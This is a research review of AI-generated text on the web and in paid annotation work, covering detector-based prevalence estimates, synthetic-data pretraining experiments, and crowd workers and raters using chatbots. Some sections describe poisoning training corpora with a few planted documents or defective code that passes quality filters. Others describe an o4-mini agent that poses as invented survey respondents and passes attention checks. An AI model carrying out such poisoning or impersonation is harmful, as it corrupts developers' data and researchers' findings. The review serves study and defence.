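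Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. This excluded 42% of all captures, many of them log-in screens and menus. If none of the excluded pages would have been flagged, Pew's 10% would be 17% of the remainder, and correcting for a sensitivity of 72% would raise it to a little over 20%. This rough calculation leaves about ten percentage points unexplained. The two teams also extracted the text differently and used different detector thresholds. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew's uncorrected count, but they don't estimate how much of the gap each cause explains.

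Their false positive rates are well founded. They treated almost every flag on a page crawled before 2022 as a mistake, which gave a rate of 4.5% for English pages and 28.5% for pages that mix English with another language. As a check, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Their sensitivity figures are weaker. Outside English, Open Pangram detected only 36% of generated benchmark texts, and the benchmark lacked major languages such as French, Spanish and Japanese. The team used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but their fitted model implies that it did little better than chance on real web pages. The estimate therefore depends mainly on one detector, and the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow. The true figure could also be higher, because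 the researchers expect texts missed by both detectors to bias their estimate downwards.

The comparisons between kinds of page are more reliable than the estimate of the overall level. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a site by how many important sites link to it. AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central group, which includes the sites of dog walkers and roofing contractors. The two least central groups accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. As in Pew's data, generated text was far more common on .com sites (29.5%) than on .edu and .gov sites (about 6%), though these estimates were all higher than Pew's.

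### New pages and the whole web

Two other studies measured only newly published text, which gives a higher share because it leaves out everything written before ChatGPT. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. They took one page per site, so small and large sites count equally. They then ran a commercial detector on each page's longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

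*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers a narrower class of page. Graphite took 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, all dated and marked up as articles in their code. Publishers add this markup largely for search engines, so the sample may lean towards sites that write for search traffic. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and found that a year after ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were mostly AI-generated. After two years, the share was 48%, and it has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

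| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
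| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

*Only the figures of Visokay and colleagues are corrected for both kinds of detector error.*

Graphite suggests that the growth stopped because publishers found that generated articles do badly in search results. That may be right, but poor search ranking matters less for training than for readers, because a crawler can collect an article that no one finds through a search engine.

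The generated share of the whole web can keep rising even when the generated share of new articles is steady. If a crawl starts with no generated pages, half of all new pages are generated, and new pages replace a fifth of the crawl every year, the generated share is 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three. It then continues to rise towards 50%, more slowly each year.

But Visokay and colleagues found that growth is speeding up. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. If Graphite's plateau is real, the extra growth must come from elsewhere, such as business pages that aren't articles, languages other than English, or old pages that their owners have rewritten with a chatbot. Detectors may also have become better or worse at recognising newer models' output, which would distort either trend.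 At the recent rate of 10.8 points a year, half of English pages would contain generated or edited text by early 2028, though the plateau in articles is a reason to doubt that the rate will hold.

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more worried about the supply of new knowledge than about the percentage of text that is machine-written. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, he points out that models got their abilities from information that people put on the web without AI, and asks what later models will be trained on if people stop producing it. Counting generated pages does not measure that supply, since a chatbot can write up an original discovery and a person can copy existing material.

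### What the new pages are like

Dolezal and colleagues also checked whether web text has changed as the share of generated text has grown. They measured several properties of the pages in each month's sample and correlated them with that share. They also surveyed representative samples of American adults about their beliefs.

Content became less diverse. In months with more generated text, pages were more similar to one another in meaning (a correlation of 0.47). Generated pages were also 33% more similar to each other than human-written pages were. Both sets were still very varied, with an average similarity of 0.070 for generated pages and 0.053 for human-written ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

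The share of pages with positive sentiment rose with the share of generated text (a correlation of 0.56), and generated pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as human-written ones. Other changes on the web over the same three years could partly explain the monthly correlations, but not the direct comparisons between generated and human-written pages.

The researchers found no measurable decline in factual accuracy, although 75% of respondents believed they were seeing more false information. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. The correlation between the share of refuted claims and the share of generated text was −0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

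This is only partly reassuring. Fifty checkers with five articles each could cover at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight per month of the study. With about 33 monthly points, a correlation must reach roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in false claims. The test also measured only errors that the checkers could recognise and refute.

The study found no significant loss of stylistic variety either, although 83% of respondents believed there had been one. It measured style by comparing the three-character sequences in different texts, a crude method that may miss habits of phrasing. Bestvater and colleagues counted such habits directly, without relying on a detector, in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and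 "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency. A model trained on recent pages will learn the new frequencies, whoever wrote the pages.

Dolezal and colleagues expect the narrower range of text to affect pretraining, but probably not later tuning, because developers mostly gather fresh data for that stage. However, fresh data has the same problem if the annotators who supply it use chatbots.

### From the crawl to the corpus

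Before training on a web crawl, developers usually extract the text, remove duplicates and filter out pages that look like junk. The share of machine-written text in a pretraining corpus can therefore differ from the share on the web.

The share of generated text in a training corpus may be higher or lower than its share of web pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain generated or edited text, compared with 15% of the shortest pages they counted. Long pages supply more tokens, so generated text may make up more of the training text than a count of pages suggests. A filter that selects for well-organised prose could raise the share further, because chatbots write that way, but a developer who gives more weight to well-known sites would lower it.

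Filters catch most of the obvious nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracks pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless text. Common Crawl captured 36 of these pages in two 2025 crawls. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents from those crawls in FineWeb, an open pretraining corpus built from Common Crawl, and found only one of them. A sentence on that page placed the Red Sox "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter had correctly scored the page as English, with 98.5% confidence. Such a filter would be even less likely to reject fluent text from a modern chatbot.

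### What happens when developers mix the two on purpose

The best evidence on how generated text affects pretraining comes from experiments in which the developer controls the mix of natural and generated text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a team mostly from Meta trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text by rephrasing crawled pages, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

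The researchers scored the models by how well they predicted human text from a range of sources. For models with 1 billion parameters, they compared each mixture with natural text alone:

| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No significant improvement |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds natural | Same score 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
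| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third natural | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds natural | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best proportion of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best proportion of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. Text rephrased by a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text rephrased by one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedia-style text was worse.

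Rephrasing may work because the model supplies only the wording, while the topics and facts, including unusual ones, come from a page that a person wrote. The natural text in the mixture also preserves the original variety of expression. A textbook chapter generated from a keyword gets its content from the model, so it tends to cover what the model was already likely to produce. The study did not test this explanation directly. Variety alone cannot explain the results, because Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts, yet did not perform best.

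The size of the speed-up also depends on the comparison, which here was with unfiltered natural text. Rewriting a messy page in clear English has some of the same effect as filtering, so a developer who already filters carefully might gain less. Synthetic text also looked less favourable as the models grew, and even the largest were small by current standards.

About a third of English web pages contain generated or edited text, but that does not mean the web is now close to an ideal mixture. The 30% in the experiment was text that the researchers had produced from sources they knew. An article generated from a headline to attract search traffic is more like the textbooks, while a person's draft polished by a chatbot is more like rephrasing. The surveys by Pew and by Visokay and colleagues put both kinds in one category, although the experiments suggest that they can have quite different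 effects.

If Graphite's detectors are right, most of the generated articles in its data were machine-written throughout. One detector found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles, and another classed 6.4% as mixed. But Graphite didn't test how well its detectors recognise a draft that a person and a chatbot produced together.

Comparing models trained on older and newer crawls would test unselected text more directly, but the crawls would differ in more than their amount of generated text. Common Crawl changed its crawling policy during the years that Visokay and colleagues studied, and the share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54%. A model trained on a newer crawl could therefore perform worse because of generated text or other changes in the crawl, and it could perform better even if generated text did some damage.

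### Whether filtering still matters

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power it is best not to filter, whereas the usual response if generated text is harmful is to filter more strictly. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the loosest keeping about half of the text and the strictest only 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going through the same text many times.

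Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million parameters, however long it trained. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually outperformed all the others. A strict filter leaves too little text for a large model, which after many passes would learn more from the removed text than from another pass over the text that remains.

Adding documents made of random letters did surprisingly little harm to larger models, which came close to the performance they had without them. Adding a limited number of ordinary web documents with their words in scrambled order even helped the 330-million-parameter model. The scrambled documents still show which words occur together, and a large enough model can use that.

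For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text would outperform training on filtered text at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26, so reaching that point would take about 2,000 times more computing. They cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030, a tenth of the requirement. Filtering therefore remains useful for today's models even if their argument is correct.

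They also offer a simple theory of why junk data does less harm to large models. Suppose the training data contain several separate tasks, some useful and some junk, and a model can represent only a limited number of them. Its extra error is the sum of the squared strengths of the tasks it leaves out. With three tasks of strength 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for two leaves out the weakest and has an extra error of 1² = 1, while a model with room for all three has none. A large model can store the junk separately from the useful tasks, so the junk doesn't interfere with them.

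The proof assumes that the model can tell from the input which task it faces. That is plausible for scrambled words, but a generated article about the capital of France looks much like a human one. If the article gives the wrong city, the model has two conflicting answers to the same question and no clear way to treat them as separate tasks. The result also doesn't contradict the lasting error that Dohmatob and colleagues derived, because extra capacity doesn't help when real and synthetic data give different answers to the same kind of input.

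Mohri and colleagues recognise this limit. They expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough, but they argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. To check, they took exam questions in four subjects, found crawled documents with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. Astronomy questions had on average 2.0 supporting documents and 0.14 contradicting ones, and the other three subjects had similar or better ratios.

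All of that text dates from before 2023. The paper describes it as unclear whether the growing amount of generated content will be harmful. In its account, that depends less on the amount than on how often the content contains errors that look correct, a rate that Dolezal and colleagues could measure only roughly.

### A few planted documents

Prevalence is also a poor guide to risk when someone wants to influence a model. Researchers found in 2025 that a small, fixed number of planted documents can affect a model, so an attacker doesn't need to control any particular share of the corpus. If, for illustration, 500 documents were enough, they would make up 0.05% of a corpus of a million documents and 0.00005% of a corpus of a billion. A random sample of 10,000 documents would include about five of them from the smaller corpus but almost certainly none from the larger one.

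Planted text doesn't have to be machine-written, but chatbots make it easy to produce in many versions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether such text survives the extraction and filtering that turn web pages into a corpus. Developers design those filters to remove low-quality pages, and well-written propaganda doesn't count as low-quality. Models trained on the planted text showed its effect at every size tested, including when the text was not formatted as a chat. After further tuning on example conversations, the effect was weaker in larger models. This is somewhat encouraging for chatbots, but less so for anyone who builds on an untuned model.

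Code is vulnerable in the same way. The tool Poison Fountain feeds crawlers deliberately defective programs. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 93.6% of the tool's output passed a reconstruction of the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, although an audit had found defects in about two-thirds of the samples. The paper recommends checking whether content is correct, or where it came from, because surface quality reveals neither. Even a filter that removed half the generated text from a corpus might leave enough planted material for the poisoning to work.

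## Annotators who use language models to do their work

Developers who pay people to produce data can still receive generated text, because annotators can pass the work to a chatbot. Online platforms mostly pay a fixed sum per task, so workers who finish sooner earn more per hour, and copying a task into a chatbot takes seconds. In one experiment described below, workers who admitted using a model spent 22% less time on each summary, which at a fixed price per summary works out to 28% more pay per hour.

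Contractors on commercial training projects face similar pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, and its competitors. Nearly all worked on language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating answers. They were paid a lower rate for overtime.

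Most of the measurements come from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two marketplaces where researchers hire people for short online tasks. Both forbid workers from using AI to complete tasks, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Prolific advertises "100% human" participants. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes this promise as central to the appeal of such platforms.

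A worker may have a model write a text, or may choose a label after seeing a model's suggestion. A program may also do the whole job with no person involved. Each of these cases needs separate evidence. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) rates tasks that involve a lot of writing as having the highest risk, and researchers have studied those tasks the longest.

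### Summaries written by chatbots

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They ran the study in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, and chose this task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Horta Ribeiro and West had run a version of it with another colleague before that release, so they could compare the new summaries with 128 that were certainly written by people.

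The researchers trained a classifier on those summaries and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote following the same instructions. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back for testing. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

The researchers collected 46 new summaries from 44 workers. The classifier rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely generated than human-written, and gave 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability of being generated. Because the sample is small, the margin of error for the 33% figure runs from 20% to 45%.

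The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. That is a weak check, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in six. The pasted summaries are more informative. Many workers pasted pieces of the original abstract, which doesn't require a chatbot. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared almost no text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of those.

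Veselovsky and colleagues, joined by three more authors, then repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific for *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). Three ways of counting gave estimates of language model use between 33% and 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had pasted text and 9% of summaries from those who had not. Of the added authors, Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and David Rothschild has advised it. The result is more credible because it was unfavourable to the company.

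This article appeared in February 2025, but the researchers collected the first Prolific sample only four to six weeks after the Mechanical Turk one, so both estimates describe the summer of 2023. Chatbots are now better and far more widely used, so the present rate on a similar task could well be higher, unless platforms have become much better at preventing their use.

The generated summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries, and earlier work had found this measure to correlate with people's judgements of quality. But the generated summaries were much more similar to one another, scoring 46% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27% for the human ones. A developer who inspects submissions one at a time would probably prefer the generated summaries and would notice the loss of variety only by comparing many of them.

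### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

In a second experiment in the same article, the researchers tested whether they could prevent this. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers got a direct request not to use a language model, some got an indirect one ("Please do your best to summarize the abstract in your own words") and some got none. The researchers combined each of these with either no obstacle, an abstract shown as an image so that workers couldn't copy it, or a block on copying and pasting.

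Estimated language model use fell from 27.6% with no request and no obstacle to 15.9% with a direct request and an image, a reduction of about two-fifths. Each version had only around 80 workers, so the individual rates are rough, but the direct request and both obstacles had statistically significant effects overall. The indirect request lowered use by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

These measures have drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer keywords in their summaries, perhaps because they avoided phrases from the original that might look suspicious. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best signs that a worker used a chatbot. The image obstacle was soon outdated, because ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were still writing the article.

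Asking workers afterwards isn't reliable either. The researchers had strong evidence that 31 workers had used a language model, such as an implausibly short completion time or text from ChatGPT's web interface copied in with the answer, but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 workers admitted using one although neither this evidence nor the classifier had pointed to them, so detection missed some users too.

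Other self-reports give a similar overall figure. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. This is the share of people who reported the habit, so a model didn't necessarily write a third of the answers in any particular survey.

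Prolific now sells its own checks, and reports that the one for AI-written text wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine answers and that 98.7% of its flags are correct. The second figure depends on how common AI-written answers are. Suppose the check catches 80% of them. If 30% of answers are AI-written, about 98% of flags will be correct, but if only 1% are, that share drops to 57% and the rest of the flags fall on honest workers.

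### What researchers have seen in their own data

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from online workers, and 44 of those 100 said they had seen language model use in their data. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience. Experienced researchers may recognise model use more easily, or may simply have run more studies. The sample came from mailing lists, social media and direct emails, so people who had already encountered the problem may have been more likely to respond.

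These observations don't measure how much of each dataset was generated. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. Only five had used an automated detector. A worker who edits the output and waits a few minutes before submitting it would show neither of the common signs.

Most of the 44 researchers had expected the problem. Thirty-one had taken precautions, usually a warning (21) or attention checks (19), which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. Ten had disabled copying and pasting. All 31 saw model use anyway, though the survey can't show how much more there would have been without the precautions.

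How researchers handled the suspected answers matters more for training data. Of the 44, 25 excluded the answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them with no special treatment. Anyone who later used the datasets from those six would have taken the answers for human work. Generated text could realistically enter a training set this way, since 38 of the 100 experienced researchers had collected free text to train machine-learning models. Nine of the 155 respondents also admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had not asked them to refrain.

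### When annotators see a suggested label

Preference data consists mostly of choices, so experiments on labels are closer to RLHF than experiments on summaries. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 Prolific workers. The workers read quotes from recorded community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York, and marked which themes each quote contained. Five people annotated each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

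Some workers saw only the quote. Others also saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text labeled as coming from an AI, or as answers already highlighted. The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's suggestions the workers also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

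*Share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.*

The suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Without them, annotators found only four quotes out of 200 from people who based their vaccine decision on data. With suggestions shown as text, they found 19, which made this the joint second most common personal motive.

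The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model against the annotators' labels using F1, a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Testing a model against labels it helped produce therefore partly measures how much its suggestions influenced the annotators.

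It is harder to tell whether the labels got worse. Themes in conversation are a matter of interpretation, the unassisted workers often disagreed, and some workers who saw a suggestion may have noticed a theme they would otherwise have missed. Those who saw suggestions reported greater confidence and failed comprehension questions no more often than the others. They weren't faster, but they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions, which makes the times harder to compare. The workers had no special knowledge of the communities, and experts might resist suggestions more.

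The agreement figures are worrying for preference data because developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Suppose three raters work independently and each picks the better answer 80% of the time. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time, although the three often disagree. If all three instead copy a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, they always agree, but the majority is right only 85% of the time. Copying therefore raises agreement while making the majority less accurate, even though the chatbot is more accurate than any single rater.

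Using several chatbots would help only if they made different mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of unassisted annotators, so its labels evidently resembled GPT-4's more than the annotators'.

### Models that favour their own kind

When a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the chatbot is acting as a judge, just as a model does when a developer openly uses it in place of raters. A judge has self-preference if it rates its own answers more highly than their quality warrants. To show self-preference, a study has to find that the model picks its own answers more often than people or an objective check would, because those answers may really be better.

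Preference leakage is a less obvious version of the problem, in which the judge favors an answer written by a related model rather than by itself. That model may have learned from examples the judge generated, or the two may belong to the same family. If a developer tunes one model on GPT-4o's demonstrations and another on text written by people, then asks GPT-4o to compare them, the first model has an advantage that doesn't come from being more useful.

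Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a modest bias can matter. If a judge's bias adds half a point to the score of an answer from a related model, the judge will choose that answer over an equally good one 62% of the time instead of 50%. In 100 comparisons, chance could hide this gap of 12 percentage points. In 10,000, the preference would be clear and repeatable, but the developer might mistake it for a difference in quality.

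So when raters secretly use a chatbot, the damage depends on which chatbot they use and which models wrote the answers. If neither answer comes from a model related to the chatbot, self-preference has little effect, although the chatbot's general preferences still influence the ratings. If one does, the rater's vote may go to that answer because its style resembles the chatbot's own. A developer who chooses the judge model can check whether it is related to the models being compared, but can't do this when raters hide which chatbot they use.

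### Better labels from people with tools

None of this means that raters should work without models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset that people and models built together at the company Skywork AI. In one experiment, annotators checked existing preference pairs under three different working conditions. The researchers trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and averaged its scores over several benchmarks. The reward model they started from averaged 71.0.

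| What annotators had to work with | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The same, with notes written by a model | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and chatbots | +3.2 |

The notes listed the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Under the full procedure, annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and they had a model run code to see whether it worked. They could ask chatbots for help but were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model.

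In a related test, models that filtered the data without people added only 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. They did 0.9 points better when their instructions included similar examples that people had already labelled. Liu and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several models and randomised the order of the two answers to guard against biased judges.

The benefit of the full procedure looks real, but it's hard to tell which part produced it. Each group of pairs was different, and before the experiment reward models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points between groups. That difference is larger than the gain from people working alone and close to the gain from the notes. The full procedure's gain of 3.2 points is well beyond that, but it combines the effects of search, running code and advice from chatbots. The measurement is also indirect, because it shows that the reward model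 improved but not how many individual labels were right.

The conflict with Schroeder and colleagues' results is smaller than it seems. Their workers saw a model's opinion on a question with no agreed answer and had nothing to check it against. Skywork's annotators could look up a fact or see whether a program ran. They were also allowed to use models, so they had no reason to hide it and the company could set rules for it. A rater who secretly copies a chatbot's choice works faster but doesn't check the answer.

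### Bots in place of people

A program that does the whole task is a more serious problem. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*, 2025), Westwood tested a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini to answer surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

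The answers also fit the invented people's backgrounds. Those without a high school education named 30% of US state capitals correctly, while those with postgraduate degrees named 95.5%. Older ones were more likely to own their homes. A researcher checking for careless or contradictory answers would find few.

This shows what a program can do when someone has it take a survey, but not how many such programs are in use. Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure.

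Prolific funded a study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), that collected 5,200 responses in 13 samples from ten platforms. Prolific's detection tool flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% from any other platform. The flagged responses were mostly poor, whereas chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. This suggests that the bots on Mechanical Turk were mainly the simple scripts that have plagued online surveys for decades. The study also found signs of people using language models to answer open-ended or difficult questions.

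The low figures depend on how well the tool works. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI agents in a trial and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of this size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 2.4%. More seriously, the trial used only five agents, four well-known products and one built by Prolific, so it can't show whether the tool would catch an agent designed to evade it. The survey participants also had high approval ratings, so newer accounts may be worse.

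Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't verify the result because the company hasn't given them access to the tool. Two authors work for Prolific, and a third once advised it. The study's other main conclusion, that platforms with their own panels of participants provide better data and value than marketplaces that resell access, also suits Prolific, which has such a panel. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has cited the results in an open letter on the dispute. Westwood's reputation is also at stake, because the dispute is about whether his widely reported warning was justified.

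In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood conflates people who use a model for help, programs that complete a survey when a person gives them a link, and programs that operate on a platform under a lasting identity. Westwood tested the second group and, they argue, drew conclusions about the third. A program on a well-run platform would need to build up an account history and escape checks on its device and behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood has withheld his code. *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026. Its authors include Gordon and Rothschild, who declare ties to Prolific.

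The distinction is sound. Westwood might reasonably fear that publishing the code would help fraudsters, and Prolific might reasonably fear that opening up its tool would help them evade it. In either case, outsiders cannot check an important part of the evidence.

Independent counts haven't settled the matter. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If inattentive people fail these tests more often online than in a supervised room, 2.4% is too low a baseline and some of the apparent bots are human. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suspected bots in a dataset from Prolific, but conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the patterns they had relied on could not prove bots were present.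 CloudResearch, a competitor of Prolific with a similar commercial interest, estimates that real AI agents account for less than 0.1% of cases but expects capable ones to become cheaper.

On the better-run platforms, the problem of people using chatbots is therefore better established than that of bots replacing people. Mechanical Turk is considerably worse, even if old-fashioned scripts cause most of the trouble there. These figures could soon be out of date, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

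### Inside commercial feedback work

Most evidence about companies that sell training data comes from leaks and interviews. The magazine *Inc.* obtained internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a project that was supposed to use experts to train Google's AI systems. Landymore summarises the magazine's report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, an article for the website Futurism. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

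Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting ChatGPT's output. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers got paid anyway, that nobody checked whether contributors had the required degrees, and that some people the company removed came back by disguising their location. One said another team had passed 800 spammers to theirs at once.

A Scale AI spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received any data. The documents do show that Scale AI's staff looked for annotators' use of language models. They don't show what share of submissions involved it, or how much of that work reached Google or affected its models.

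Other leaked files are consistent with this but add little about scale. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as "cheating", which could mean many things besides using a chatbot. Some files listed people whom the company had banned by mistake, so honest workers can evidently lose income when companies try to catch cheats.

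Checking identities at sign-up may not help much if people later sell their accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pay more than accounts in poorer countries. A buyer may be a skilled and conscientious rater, but the developer no longer knows who is making the judgements.

### From summaries to preference ratings

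None of these studies measured how often paid preference raters consult a chatbot, and the results of the summary experiments may not apply to them. Summarising takes several minutes, and a chatbot can do nearly all of it. Choosing between two short answers takes one click, so copying them into a chatbot could take longer than reading them. Raters have more reason to use a chatbot when the answers are long or technical, or when they must also write a justification. They may therefore use chatbots most on difficult comparisons, where developers most need expert judgement.

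The workforce is also different, since the 40 or so contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT had passed a screening test, and a contractor with steady work has more to lose than someone who does a single one-dollar task. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts supervised and identity-checked work at lower risk, but notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against determined evasion. The Scale AI documents show that an expert project can also go badly wrong when hiring outpaces checking.

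Language model use is harder to detect in ratings than in text. The classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues relied on would not work on ratings, because a click has no writing style. A developer can record how long raters take and whether they paste text, but these records would not reveal a rater who uses a language model on a second device.

A developer could still estimate the share of ratings that come from a chatbot by looking at raters' errors. Suppose it mixes in comparisons on which a popular chatbot picks the worse answer 90% of the time, while supervised raters without a chatbot do so 20% of the time. If the project's raters pick the worse answer 41% of the time, about 30% of the ratings probably came from the chatbot, since (41 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.3. The same correction can be used to estimate the true share of web pages that are generated from the share that a detector flags.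 The method works only if the developer has correctly guessed which chatbot the raters use, and suitable comparisons will become harder to find as chatbots improve.

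## Why raters approve fluent falsehoods, and what checking online does

A rater who never uses a chatbot can still give a false approval, accepting a wrong answer as right. Checking facts takes more time than anything else in the job, and on an unfamiliar subject the rater may not know what to check. Raters who are short of time or knowledge judge partly by qualities they can see at once, such as a confident tone, a respectable length, tidy bullet points or agreement with what the user already thinks.

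### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what an overall rating captures. Workers on Prolific looked for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and other workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5. A refusal to fulfill the request lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and raters agreed less about whether a text contained any (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

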